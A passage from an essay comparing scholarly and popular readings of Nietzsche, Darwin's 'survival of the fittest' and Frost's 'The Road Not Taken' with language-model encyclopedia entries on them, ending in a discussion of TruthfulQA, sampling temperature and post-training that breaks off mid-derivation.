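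Much of Kaufmann's reading has survived. Nietzsche does say that the noble person has power over himself, and nothing in the *Genealogy* or *Beyond Good and Evil* resembles the Nazi programme for the Jews. Later critics dispute how Kaufmann handled Nietzsche's politics. The Italian philosopher Domenico Losurdo accused Nietzsche's defenders of a "hermeneutics of innocence", the habit of treating his harshest statements as allegory. In Thesis Eleven's *Interview with Matthew Sharpe, translator of Domenico Losurdo, Nietzsche, Philosopher of Reaction* (2025), Sharpe says that liberal readings such as Kaufmann's "domesticate" the many passages against equality and democracy.

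Losurdo, in *Nietzsche, the Aristocratic Rebel*, takes Nietzsche's remarks about slavery, war, colonial expansion and eugenics literally, but Losurdo's publisher stresses that he refuses to view them from the perspective of the mid-twentieth century. He compares Nietzsche with other nineteenth-century writers on politics and eugenics, and concludes that Nietzsche consistently opposed equality. This is a serious charge, but it differs from the popular reading of Nietzsche as a forerunner of Nazism. Sharpe (2022), in *Unifying, comparative, critical and metacritical*, says that Losurdo also tries to explain how Nietzsche's "aristocratic radicalism" could appeal to thinkers across the political spectrum. A review of the English edition, also titled *Nietzsche, the Aristocratic Rebel* (2026), goes further and calls Nietzsche a "far-right German philosopher", a label that fits his views on rank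 much better than his views on nations.

Holub concludes that Nietzsche was not an antisemite in the 1880s sense, which referred to a political movement, but that he held prejudices about Jews throughout his adult life, starting before he met Wagner. A review titled *Nietzsche's Jewish Problem* (2017) finds that this supposed middle position comes close to an outright prosecution of Nietzsche. Leiter objects that Holub relies on private letters and on notes that Nietzsche chose not to publish. He argues that the published books attack a morality that Jews and Christians share, and that Nietzsche directs his worst abuse at Christianity. Leiter's objection to relying on discarded notes would also apply to anyone who used *The Will to Power* to portray Nietzsche as a Nazi.

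Even Leiter, though, agrees with Losurdo that Nietzsche was illiberal and anti-egalitarian, so rejecting the link to Nazism does not imply that he was a liberal.

### The LLMpedia entries

All three LLMpedia models wrote an entry on Nietzsche from memory, and none endorsed the popular reading of him as a forerunner of Nazism. DeepSeek V3.2 came closest to the standard popular correction. It wrote in its entry, *Friedrich Nietzsche*, that people have claimed him as a precursor of Nazism, "though scholars widely reject" this as a "gross misappropriation" of writings against nationalism and antisemitism. It added that his influence had often been distorted, particularly by his sister's editing.

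DeepSeek's first claim is sound but limited. Holub and Leiter agree that Nietzsche opposed the antisemites of his day. The second claim repeats the story about Elisabeth without the doubts that both of them raise. The entry also leaves out Nietzsche's defence of slavery and his hostility to democracy, so a student who read it would learn that the Nazis misused his work but not which of his views they found useful.

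GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia entry of the same title was more cautious. It wrote that "selective editing" by Nietzsche's sister and associations during the Nazi era had provoked disputes about misappropriation and distortion, but not who was right. Unlike DeepSeek, it mentioned his politics, but only as "alleged elitism" and anti-democratic tendencies that scholars debate. The word "alleged" is misplaced, since his elitism is one of the few things on which Losurdo and Leiter agree. GPT-5-mini also gave critics of Enlightenment egalitarianism as examples of "herd morality". This is backwards, because Nietzsche himself criticized Enlightenment egalitarianism and associated the herd with equality.

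The same model was firmer in LLMpedia's *Übermensch*, where it wrote that German nationalists and some Nazis had "infamously appropriated and distorted" the idea. Yet the fact box at the top of the entry lists fascism among the things the idea influenced. The two statements are compatible, since an idea can influence a movement that distorts it, but someone who only glanced at the box would come away with something closer to the folk reading. The difference between GPT-5-mini's two entries also suggests that one entry is not enough to judge a model's firmness.

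Llama 3.3-70B's LLMpedia entry gave the folk reading the most space. According to the entry, critics associate Nietzsche's ideas with fascism and nationalism, and people used them to justify totalitarianism under Mussolini and Stalin. It then cited Kaufmann and the German biographer Rüdiger Safranski for the reply that this is a misinterpretation and that his philosophy is a call for individual freedom and creativity. Mussolini did admire Nietzsche, but Stalin's regime appealed to Marx and Lenin, and Soviet writers commonly treated Nietzsche as a forerunner of fascism. Stalin's name may be there only because it so often follows Mussolini's in lists of dictators. The defence in the entry is much like Kaufmann's from 1950, and the entry includes none of the later criticism.

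Llama's output also included a second folk reading, that Nietzsche thought "a new, master morality is needed to promote individual greatness". In Nietzsche's account, master morality is the older of the two moralities, and he associates it with ancient Greece and Rome. He also doesn't simply tell readers to adopt it. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he says that higher civilisations mix the two, sometimes "within one soul", and in the *Genealogy*, he suggests that being a battleground between them is a mark of a higher nature. Llama's sentence still has some basis, because Nietzsche plainly prefers the noble values and ends the first essay of the *Genealogy* by asking whether one should wish with all one's strength for the old conflict to flare up again.

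DeepSeek rejected the Nazi claim more firmly than the other models did, but it also gave the definition of the will to power that a Nazi would have liked best, "a fundamental impulse toward expansion and domination". This definition has more support in Nietzsche's text than the folk readings do. In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes life as appropriation, injury, conquest and, at the mildest, exploitation, and says that a living body tries to grow and gain ascendancy because life is will to power. Kaufmann's emphasis on self-mastery fits other passages, including the praise of people who have power over themselves. Domination also need not be physical, since in the *Genealogy* the weak defeat their masters by changing what everyone calls good. DeepSeek's phrase is therefore a fair summary of one important passage but too narrow for the whole idea.

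None of these entries mentions Baeumler, Holub or Losurdo, even though the models were instructed to include dozens of proper names. The entries present a dispute between the popular reading and its correction, with little sign that specialists have also criticised the correction.

This result differs from the one for Machiavelli, where DeepSeek, given the same kind of prompt, listed the disputed maxim as the book's own advice. A model can evidently give the folk reading of one classic and the popular correction of another, so a single book can't show that it generally tends to give folk readings. The Nietzsche entries are single texts, so they can't establish a default either. A test would have to count answers like DeepSeek's separately from answers that both reject the Nazi label and report what Nietzsche wrote about slavery and rank.

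## Darwin and "survival of the fittest"

Darwin did not coin "survival of the fittest", but he did use it, despite a popular correction that says he never did. Dated letters and editions establish both facts. The folk reading takes him to mean that the strong do prevail over the weak, or that they should, and dates alone can't settle whether he meant either.

### How the phrase got into the *Origin*

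Herbert Spencer first used "survival of the fittest" in print in October 1864, in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, five years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He offered it as another term for what Darwin had called natural selection.

Darwin adopted Spencer's phrase at the urging of Alfred Russel Wallace, who had worked out natural selection independently. In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, Wallace complained that intelligent people kept misunderstanding the term "natural selection". It seemed to require someone to do the selecting, and critics such as the French philosopher Paul Janet objected that the process could not work without thought and direction. Wallace blamed Darwin's constant comparisons with animal breeders and his habit of writing about nature as if it made choices. He thought Spencer's phrase stated the facts so plainly that nobody could misunderstand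 it.

Darwin, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July [1866]*, called "survival of the fittest" an excellent expression but pointed out that it could not be the subject of a verb. One can write that natural selection preserves a useful variation, but "survival of the fittest preserves it" is awkward. He also thought "natural selection" was too widely used to give up, and joked that its fate would depend on the survival of the fittest. He promised to use Wallace's preferred phrase in his next book, since the fourth edition of the *Origin* was almost printed.

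Darwin kept the promise. The Darwin Correspondence Project, which publishes his letters, counts six uses of the phrase in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). For the fifth edition of the *Origin* (1869), he added it to the heading of chapter 4, seven places in that chapter and six places elsewhere, according to the project's notes on Wallace's letter. The claim that he never used it is therefore true only of the first four editions.

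The Darwin Correspondence Project's *survival fittest*, for example, correctly attributes the phrase to Spencer. The popular correction probably grew out of this accurate one, which is easy to misremember as "Darwin had nothing to do with it".

Wallace was too optimistic about the new phrase. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, the philosopher James Martineau had already misread it as "survival of the better" by 1871, and Spencer had to defend it. Others have since taken it to mean the survival of the strongest or healthiest. But Spencer's wording wasn't the only cause of such misreadings. In May 1860, more than four years before Spencer printed the phrase, Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell about a squib in a Manchester newspaper, which joked that Darwin had proved "might is right" and so justified every cheating tradesman.

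### How a weaker animal can be fitter

Natural selection requires individuals to differ in ways their offspring tend to inherit, and to produce more offspring than can survive and breed. Inherited differences that improve an individual's chances of surviving and breeding in its surroundings then tend to become more common in the next generation. Over many generations, the population changes.

Darwin's examples in the *Origin* include the beetles of Madeira, many of which cannot fly. He suggested that the beetles that took flight most readily were blown out to sea, so those that flew least survived best. He thought disuse had also shrunk their wings.

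As an invented example, suppose an island has 900 powerful fliers and 100 feeble ones. Because of the wind, only 40% of the powerful fliers survive to breed, compared with 50% of the feeble ones. Each breeder leaves an average of 2.5 offspring of its own type. The next generation then contains 900 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 900 powerful fliers and 100 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 125 feeble ones, so the feeble share rises from 10% to about 12%. If conditions stay the same, the ratio of feeble to powerful fliers grows by a factor of 1.25 each generation. Feeble fliers are the majority after ten generations and about 91% of the population after twenty.

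The feeble fliers are fitter because they leave an average of 1.25 offspring each, compared with 1 for the powerful fliers. They would still be fitter if the powerful fliers won every fight against them. In a sheltered valley, where flying is safe and helps a beetle find food, the powerful fliers might be fitter.

Fitness also depends on how many offspring the survivors leave. If feeble fliers that survived to breed left just 1.8 offspring each, the average for all feeble fliers would fall to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, and powerful fliers would make up a growing share of the population even though more of them died young.

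In "survival of the fittest", "fit" means "suited". The Darwin Correspondence Project explains the phrase as shorthand for the survival of the organisms best suited to take advantage of their circumstances. Darwin used "struggle for existence" metaphorically. He included success in leaving offspring in the term, and gave the example of a plant at the edge of a desert, which struggles against drought rather than against another organism.

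Even the superlative "fittest" is a little misleading. Wallace remarked that nature does not so much select special variations as exterminate the most unfavourable ones. A beetle can leave offspring without being the fittest on its island.

Darwin sometimes wrote less carefully. He ends the chapter on instinct with a general law of nature that includes "let the strongest live and the weakest die", which is probably the line in the *Origin* that best supports the folk reading. But he is explaining the behaviour of young cuckoos and slave-making ants, not arguing that people *should* let the weak die, and his example of the Madeira beetles shows that he did not think strength always wins.

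### The tautology objection

A common objection is that the phrase is empty, because if "the fittest" means "those that survive", then "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive. Wallace nearly invited this objection when he recommended the phrase as a definition of a principle that was "necessary & self evident". The philosopher Karl Popper made a version of the objection in the 1970s, then publicly changed his mind in 1978.

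The standard reply is that fitness is a propensity, or a tendency to leave offspring, which is different from the number an organism actually leaves. Susan Mills and John Beatty defended this view in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an animal can be fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds. In the simplest version, an organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring. To calculate this, multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability and add up the results:

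*w* = Σ *n* × P(*n*)

On this definition, the fittest do not always survive. A flood might drown most of the feeble beetles while they shelter on the ground, and the less fit type would then produce more offspring that year. Biologists can also estimate fitness without waiting to see which type survives, by studying how wing size affects a beetle's chances in the wind. Their estimate could be wrong, which would be impossible if fitness meant survival.

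The simple version of the propensity view has a problem. Suppose every parent of one type leaves two offspring each year, while every parent of another type leaves one in a bad year and three in a good year. If good and bad years are equally common, both types average two. But over one bad year and one good year, the steady type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the variable type by only 1 × 3 = 3. Defenders of the view therefore need a more complicated definition that accounts for this variability.

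Darwin's theory would not be a tautology even if the slogan were. Wallace noticed that Darwin used "natural selection" both for the preservation of favourable variations and for the change this produces, and Darwin called the criticism "unanswerable". Survival of the fittest refers only to the preservation, while the change also requires inheritance. If beetles did not resemble their parents, the wind could drown strong fliers every year without making the next generation weaker fliers.

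Whether there is enough variation is also a factual question, and Wallace and Darwin disagreed about it. Wallace believed that every part of every species was always varying, but Darwin thought this claim was too strong.

### What Darwin wrote about people

The *Origin* says very little about humans. The evidence for a social reading is mostly in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where Darwin writes that civilised societies protect the weak with asylums, poor laws and vaccination. He says that the weak therefore have children, which must be "highly injurious to the race of man". He adds that people could not suppress their sympathy for the helpless without damaging "the noblest part of our nature", and that they must bear the bad effects.

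Two other passages are harder to reconcile with the popular picture of Darwin as purely a biologist. In one, he predicts that civilised races will almost certainly exterminate and replace "savage" ones. In the other, near the end of the book, he says there should be open competition, and laws and customs should not prevent the most able from succeeding best and raising the most children. But he adds that habit, reasoning, education and religion have done more than natural selection to improve people's moral qualities.

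Historians disagree about how much weight to give this material. In their biography *Darwin* (1991), Adrian Desmond and James Moore argue that competition, imperialism and racial extermination were part of his thinking from the start and that he always meant his theory to explain human society. Robert Bannister, in *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth* (1979), argues that critics largely invented the supposed movement. EBSCO's *Social Darwinism* notes that historians applied the term retrospectively and that some consider it incorrect.

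In *Social Spencerism*, Delaney objects to putting Darwin's name on ideas that Spencer had applied to society. He has a point about Spencer, who published *Social Statics*, a defence of minimal government, eight years before the *Origin*. Spencer didn't need Darwin to reach his politics, but that doesn't show what Darwin believed. In an 1872 letter to Heinrich Fick, a Swiss law professor, Darwin complained that trade unions opposed competition, and he thought this opposition would be a great evil for human progress.

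The popular correction therefore understates the best case for the social reading. Darwin thought that natural selection had shaped human societies, that weakening it had harmful effects, and that competition should continue. But in the passage about asylums he considered abandoning the weak and rejected it, which counts strongly against anyone who uses him to justify it.

### What models wrote about Darwin

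Llama 3.3-70B wrote that Spencer coined the phrase in three LLMpedia entries, *Natural selection*, *Darwinism* and *survival of the fittest*. In the last, it defined the phrase in terms of being better adapted. It also rejected the charge that the idea promotes social Darwinism, arguing that natural selection is "not a prescription for human behavior". This answers the folk reading well, but when Llama wrote that Darwin popularised the phrase in the *Origin*, it did not mention that the phrase was missing from the first four editions.

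In LLMpedia's *Charles Darwin*, however, the same model wrote that Darwin "developed the concept of Survival of the fittest". Most readers would probably conclude that the phrase was his, though the claim is defensible if "concept" means natural selection. In LLMpedia's *Social Darwinism*, Llama compared the phrase to the belief that "the strong will thrive and the weak will perish". It gave the folk meaning in one entry and the biological meaning in another. The meaning it gives by default may depend on whether the question is about biology or politics, and a test of the model would need to allow for that.

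DeepSeek V3.2 gave one of the best short definitions of "survival of the fittest" in LLMpedia's *natural selection* article, where it used the phrase as another term for "differential reproductive success". But in the *Herbert Spencer* article, it wrote that Spencer had coined the phrase before the *Origin*. Spencer coined it after the *Origin*, and the error could leave a reader thinking that Darwin built his biology on a social slogan.

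GPT-5-mini did not use "survival of the fittest" in any of seven related LLMpedia entries, including *Charles Darwin* and, more surprisingly, *Herbert Spencer*. It did repeat the popular defence of Darwin, describing social Darwinism in *On the Origin of Species* as a misappropriation that began with interpreters such as Spencer. In *Darwinism*, it wrote of the "political misuse" of evolutionary ideas. Yet in *Social Darwinism*, it listed Darwin's work among the ideology's key antecedents.

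GPTKB, a database of short factual statements that researchers elicit from language models, also provides a little evidence about a newer model, GPT-5.1. In the entry *Social Darwinism*, GPT-5.1 listed the theory as based on Darwin's ideas but "notEndorsedBy" him. The prompt had already described the theory as an application of his ideas, so only the denial is informative. That denial is too simple, given what Darwin wrote about competition in the *Descent*.

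GPT-5-mini's biography of Darwin describes the *Descent* as a book about human origins and sexual selection. None of the LLMpedia entries mentions the book's passages on asylums, competition or extermination. As with Nietzsche, the models often reported that people had misused Darwin without saying what in his books had attracted those people.

### Darwin and the *Übermensch*

In its LLMpedia entry on the *Übermensch*, Llama wrote that Darwin and Spencer, "who discussed the concept of Evolution and the 'Survival of the Fittest'", had influenced Nietzsche's idea. The entry does not mention that Nietzsche rejected this interpretation in his autobiography, *Ecce Homo*, where he mocked the "scholarly oxen" who had suspected him of Darwinism because of the word *Übermensch*.

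Llama's claim could still be partly right, since influence doesn't require agreement. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche introduces the *Übermensch* by saying that humans will look to him as apes look to humans, a comparison he very probably wouldn't have chosen without the evolutionary debates of his time. But he called both Darwin and Spencer mediocre in *Beyond Good and Evil*. In *Twilight of the Idols*, under the heading "Anti-Darwin", he argued that the struggle for existence is an exception in nature, and that when it occurs, the weak keep defeating the strong because they are more numerous and cleverer, which he thought was the opposite of what Darwin's followers hoped for. Nietzsche seems to have accepted something close to the folk reading of Darwin and attacked Darwin for it.

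## Frost's "The Road Not Taken" as a celebration of nonconformity

In the folk reading of Frost's poem, a traveller bravely takes the less popular of two roads, and his life is better for it. The poem has twenty lines, so anyone can check this reading against the whole text in a couple of minutes. Such a check is harder for Machiavelli, Nietzsche and Darwin, who wrote so much that people can find a quotation to support almost any reading.

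### The poem, stanza by stanza

Frost's "The Road Not Taken" begins with the speaker walking alone through an autumn wood and coming to a fork. He is "sorry" that he can't take both roads, and he stands for a long time looking down one of them to where it bends into the undergrowth. The title refers to this road, which he does not take.

In the second stanza, the speaker takes the other road, which he calls "just as fair". He says it had "perhaps the better claim" because it was grassy and "wanted wear", meaning it lacked wear. A reader who stopped there would have decent grounds for the folk reading. But in the next two lines he takes the reason back, saying that walkers had worn the two roads "really about the same".

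In the third stanza, both roads "equally lay" that morning under leaves that nobody had trodden black. The speaker says he kept the first road for another day but doubted he would ever come back, because "way leads on to way".

The first three stanzas are in the past tense. The last moves to the future, when the speaker expects to be telling the story "with a sigh", "ages and ages hence". In the famous lines, he expects to say that he took the road "less traveled by" and that this "made all the difference", though he has already told us that the roads were about equally worn.

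Teres (2026), in *Robert Frost's Readers*, counts three places where the speaker admits that the roads were alike. The line about wear is the strongest evidence because it directly contradicts his later claim that he took the road "less traveled by." "Just as fair" describes only how the roads looked, and the untrodden leaves show only that nobody had come through that morning. A defender of the popular reading could reply that the chosen road may have been less traveled further on. The poem doesn't rule this out, but nothing in it suggests it.

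The ending also leaves open whether the choice turned out well. The speaker's sigh could express regret or contentment, and "all the difference" could be a change for the worse.

### How the last three lines took over

In *The Real Meaning of "The Road Not Taken"*, Epstein complains that he regularly hears the last three lines at graduations, almost always as an ode to rugged individualism. Quoted alone, they read as a plain statement about a brave choice in the past. This omits the earlier lines saying the two roads were worn about the same, and "I shall be telling this", the only sign that the speaker is predicting what he will say.

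The title of M. Scott Peck's self-help book *The Road Less Traveled* also leaves out the speaker. It treats the less traveled road as real, though Frost's speaker only expects to claim he took it. Many people now think this is the poem's title. Orr (2015), in *The Most Misread Poem in America*, reports that a search for "Frost's poem the road less traveled" produced more than 200,000 results.

Frost's phrases have appeared in nearly two thousand news stories over thirty-five years, by Orr's count, and in the titles or chapter headings of more than four hundred books. Advertisers have used the poem to sell Mentos, Nicorette and AIG insurance, and the job site Monster.com based a Super Bowl commercial on it. Teres adds the iMac, a Kia and a horror video game, and remarks that these companies try to get large numbers of people to buy the same product by telling them they can avoid the herd.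 He also quotes George Strait's 2001 song, in which the road less traveled "ain't for the faint of heart".

Selective quotation can't fully explain the folk reading. Orr describes a 2008 Ford commercial in New Zealand in which an actor reads the poem aloud, including the lines in which the two roads are worn about the same. As he reads, a young man at a fork imagines his possible futures, then appears as a contented driver with a woman and a child beside him. Most viewers presumably took the poem's meaning from the images, so people can evidently hear the entire poem and still come away with the folk reading.

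Teres argues that Americans have used the poem to congratulate themselves on their independence while ignoring racism, which a true nonconformist would have wanted to oppose. This is worth taking seriously as an argument about readers and advertisers, and he documents how rarely anyone has connected the poem with race. His argument about the wording is much weaker. He hears racial associations in "fair" and in the leaves trodden "black", but fallen leaves turn black when people walk on them, and he grants that some readers will find the idea far-fetched.

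### Edward Thomas and the first misreading

The scholarly readings start from Frost's friendship with the English writer Edward Thomas, whom he met in London in 1913. According to Hollis (2019), in *Edward Thomas, Robert Frost and the road to war*, they became so close that they planned to live side by side in America. Thomas was an established critic who had not yet written poetry. Poetry Foundation's *Behind the Poem* (2011) recounts that Frost pushed him to turn some of his prose into verse.

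Frost and Thomas also went for walks. Robinson (2016), in *Robert Frost*, says that Thomas could never decide which road to take and often lamented afterwards that they should have taken the other. Frost wrote the poem as a joke about this habit and sent it to Thomas in the spring of 1915, under the title "Two Roads" and without explanation.

Lawrance Thompson, Frost's biographer, says Frost expected Thomas to reply "Stop teasing me". Poetry Foundation's *David Orr Suggests Another Reading for 'The Road Not Taken'* (2016) reports that Thomas instead sent an admiring note that showed he had missed the joke. Thomas thought the speaker was a version of Frost. In a June letter, Frost had to explain that the sigh was a "mock sigh". Thomas answered in July that he doubted anybody would see the fun unless Frost told them how to laugh. Frost also complained to Thomas that a group of college students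 had taken the poem pretty seriously.

People were misreading the poem before it was published, starting with Edward Thomas, whose walks with Frost had inspired it. Graduation speakers and advertisers later spread the popular reading of it as a celebration of nonconformity, but they can't have been its only cause.

Thomas enlisted in the British army that same July. He was thirty-seven, with a wife and three children, and could have stayed at home. He died at Arras in April 1917. Hollis argues that the poem led him to enlist, and The Washington Times (2012), reviewing Hollis's book, found it convincing that the poem would "dramatically force Thomas's hand". The dates fit, but Poetry Foundation explains that Thomas had been agonising about the war for months, partly out of guilt at enjoying the countryside while others fought for it. He had also used the image of a fork in the road before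 Frost sent him "Two Roads". In his poem "The Sign-Post", written in December 1914, a traveller at a fork asks which way to go, and a voice mocks him for doubting. Frost's poem may have finally prompted Thomas to enlist, but it is hard to show that it did more than that.

### Is it only a joke?

A popular correction holds that the poem is only a joke about an indecisive friend. This is well supported as an account of why Frost wrote it. Besides the letters to Thomas, Frost wrote one to the critic Louis Untermeyer, betting that fewer than half a dozen people could tell "who was hit and where he was hit" by the poem. The joke also fits the second stanza, where the speaker says he chose the grassier road because it looked less worn, then admits that both were worn about the same.

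A joke about Frost's friend Thomas may have prompted the poem, but there is more in it than the joke. The poem does not mention a friend, and its walker is alone. Thomas wished he had gone the other way, while the speaker predicts he will say, perhaps with regret, that the road he took made all the difference. Frost had also been thinking about lonely roads before he knew Thomas. In February 1912, he wrote to the editor Susan Hayes Ward about walking near two deserted crossroads and seeing a figure approach who seemed to be himself.

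Epstein offers a different correction, that the choice "really made no difference" and the poem is about "agonizing over meaningless decisions". The second claim is a reasonable description of Thomas on a walk. The first goes beyond the text, because Frost's speaker says the roads looked alike but never that they led to the same place. He could not see past the bend, and he knew that one way would lead to another.

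A choice between equally attractive options can matter enormously. In *AI "chooses" and discusses December's favorite poem* (2023), the poet David Alpaugh imagines a student who has no reason to prefer Yale or Stanford and picks Stanford with a mental coin toss. The student will then meet different people, probably marry a different person and have different children. The choice has made all the difference, but not because fewer people went to Stanford. On this reading, the old man in Frost's last stanza could be right that his choice mattered, even if he is wrong that it mattered because he took the less traveled road.

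Many critics read the poem as a study of how people explain their choices afterwards. Orr says we like to think our own decisions put us where we are, whether we want to comfort or blame ourselves. This reading has the best support in the text because it draws on every stanza. The speaker starts explaining his choice early on, when he gives the grass as his reason and then admits that it wasn't much of one. Critics usually call this self-deception, which may be slightly too strong, because the speaker predicts his own exaggeration and so has not yet been fooled by it. Teres thinks it is unclear whether he will believe his story or merely tell it.

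Orr sets out this ironic reading sympathetically, then argues that it is not enough. He insists that the poem's own lines contradict the simple inspirational reading, but he also rejects the idea that Frost fooled millions of people with a clever joke disguised as magazine verse. He quotes the scholar Richard Poirier, who saw no point in explaining Frost's popularity away as a misconception. Orr says the poem "both is and isn't about individualism", and that the same is true of rationalisation. He reads it as a poem about having to choose that doesn't settle on either reading.

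This reading accounts for the force of the ending, which a purely ironic reading has trouble explaining, though it can sound like a way of avoiding the question. The speaker breaks off after "I", starts again with the same word, and finishes with a short, confident sentence. The boast is remarkably attractive, which would be odd if Frost wanted only to mock it. Readers who feel the pull of the last lines are responding to something in the poem, even if they then have to go back and notice that the roads were the same.

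### What models wrote about the poem

Alpaugh's Yale and Stanford example comes from a conversation he had with the free version of ChatGPT and published unedited in December 2023. He asked whether it had a favourite poem. ChatGPT offered "The Road Not Taken" and described it as "a classic exploration of choices and their consequences". When he asked why people like the poem, ChatGPT gave much the same answer. The description is vague enough to fit nearly any reading, but it isn't quite the folk reading because it doesn't say that the speaker chose bravely or well.

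ChatGPT mentioned irony only after Alpaugh quoted Orr's claim, in the subtitle of his book, that almost everyone gets the poem wrong. When Alpaugh pointed out the contradiction about how worn the roads are, ChatGPT explained that people attach significance to their past decisions. It then agreed with each interpretation he proposed, including that the "road not taken" is the less travelled road itself, which nobody could take because it never existed. These later answers are weak evidence of how ChatGPT reads the poem by default, because Alpaugh's questions already contained the interpretations.

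Alpaugh also asked for a new poem in which an old man ends by vehemently claiming that his bold choice made all the difference. ChatGPT's poem included the boast but ended by correcting it with a reminder that both paths were "equally traveled". Many readers of Frost's poem miss this because he leaves them to notice it for themselves.

In March 2025, people discussing a lecture on Frost in an online forum described ChatGPT's responses to two prompts about the poem. When asked for an interpretation in ten to twenty sentences, it reportedly gave the conventional one. When told to ignore everything it had learned about poetry and interpret the text in front of it, it wrote that the two paths were quite similar and that the difference might lie in how the speaker "frames" his decision. It left open whether the sigh was wistful or content.

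That is an anecdote about one chatbot, with no repeated runs, and the post describes the first answer without reproducing it. The second prompt also changed several things at once. It supplied the poem, including the lines about wear, and hinted that the usual interpretation was wrong. An instruction cannot delete what a model learned in training, and the critical reading is also common in the training text. ChatGPT may have read the poem more closely or just switched from one familiar interpretation to another.

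The fullest model text on the poem is LLMpedia's *The Road Not Taken*, written by DeepSeek V3.2. Its opening paragraph calls the poem "frequently misunderstood" and says that people often take it for a celebration of individualism, though its tone is "more complex and ironic". The entry contrasts the line about how worn the roads were with the speaker's later claim to have taken the less travelled one. It also reports Thompson's view that Frost was gently satirising Thomas, and says that the sigh may express relief or lament. This is a good summary of the scholarly dispute, and much better than the same model's treatment of *The Prince*.

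DeepSeek was less reliable on the history. It first dated the poem's publication to the collection *Mountain Interval* in 1915, but later gave the correct dates of August 1915 for *The Atlantic Monthly* and 1916 for the collection. It also named Susan Hayes Ward as the recipient of the draft called "Two Roads", which Frost sent to Thomas. Ward did receive the 1912 letter about the crossroads, so the model may have confused the letter with the draft.

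DeepSeek came closer to the folk reading when the poem was not its main subject. In LLMpedia's *Robert Frost*, it associated the poem's collection with "choice, individualism, and consequence" and mentioned no dispute. In LLMpedia's *Mountain Interval*, it wrote that the speaker "grapples with consequential decision-making", but later called the poem "often-misinterpreted" without saying what the misinterpretation was. A student who asked about Frost in general could easily miss the irony that DeepSeek explained in the longer entry.

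The other two models' biographies of Frost offer no real reading of the poem. GPT-5-mini's version of LLMpedia's *Robert Frost* lists the title and mentions Frost's "ironies and ambiguities" only in general. Llama 3.3-70B's version groups the poem with two others as explorations of "nature, identity, and human relationships", although the poem has only one person in it. It also contains the false claim that Frost studied at Oxford. No comparable texts from models released in 2026 seem to be public.

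DeepSeek's longer entry closely resembles the article on the poem in the volunteer-written encyclopedia that LLMpedia imitates. Both call the poem frequently misunderstood, describe its interpretation as complex, and tell the story of Thomas's indecision. DeepSeek may not have learned its reading there, since many other pages repeat the same points. But the encyclopedia article also quotes Orr's conclusion that the poem never makes a choice, and DeepSeek's entry includes nothing similar. It presents the irony as Frost's intention and the celebratory reading as a popular mistake, without mentioning Orr's objection to that correction.

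## How one reading becomes a model's default answer

DeepSeek V3.2 explained the irony in Frost's poem but listed "the ends justify the means" as advice from *The Prince*. It probably treats the two classics differently because its default reading of each depends on what people have written about it, and on what developers and users do afterwards. Researchers have measured most of these steps on factual questions or fiction, and very few on interpretations of books, so much of this explanation is still inference.

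### Learning from commentary

A base model, which has not been post-trained, probably learns to describe a classic mostly from commentary. It may also have memorised all of "The Road Not Taken", but sentences that begin "The poem is about" appear in reviews, lesson plans and speeches, not in the poem itself.

Training text almost certainly contains far more commentary on a famous work than text from the work itself. The exact proportions are unknown because the leading developers don't publish their training text, and they remove duplicates and favour some sources before training. Nobody seems to have checked, for any classic, whether a reading is as common in a model's answers as in the commentary.

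The best-known evidence that models repeat common errors is about facts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that is highly likely given the text a model learned from. It contrasts these with mistakes of ordinary incompetence, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123. A model that predicts text better should make fewer mistakes of that kind but more imitative falsehoods, because it has learned more accurately what people write.

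Lin and colleagues tested language models with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. To check whether odd phrasing caused this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores.

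The finding about size is now out of date. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that larger base models now seem to do better on the benchmark, although they are unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. They also think post-training has made models substantially more truthful.

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a separate fault. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions, partly because several wrong options were paraphrases of one another. Evans and colleagues replaced the test with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer. Models scored similarly on both, so they probably hadn't been exploiting the flaw much. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that six surface features,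 mainly the number of negations, still pick out the right answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These faults don't affect the 2021 results for free answers, which people judged by hand.

TruthfulQA tests literal truth, not interpretation, and it scores "No comment" as truthful. The reading of Nietzsche as a forerunner of Nazism isn't false in the simple way that the superstition about broken mirrors is. But a model may repeat both for the same reason, since it learns from common sentences and has no separate source of information about which of them specialists dispute.

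### Sampling from a 70:30 split

The earlier temperature example, in which 70% of continuations give the folk reading and 30% give another, also shows how often repeated answers would agree. It simplifies by treating each whole reading as a single choice.

| Temperature | Folk reading : other reading | Effective number of readings | Chance that ten answers all give the folk reading |
|---|---|---|---|
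| 1 | 70 : 30 | 1.84 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 84 : 16 | 1.54 | 19% |
| 0 (always the likeliest) | 100 : 0 | 1 | 100% |

The third column uses a measure that Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrowed from ecology. It gives the number of equally common readings that would be as varied as the actual mixture. An even split between two readings scores 2, and a model that always gives the same reading scores 1.

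A user running a model at temperature 0 cannot tell a 51:49 split between readings from a 99:1 split. The 70:30 figure is invented, and nobody has published real proportions for a disputed classic.

### How post-training tilts the odds

In one common form of post-training, developers train a reward model, a second network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. The penalty is a number β times the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers.

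At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can no longer improve the total. That requires reward − β × ln(new/old) to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

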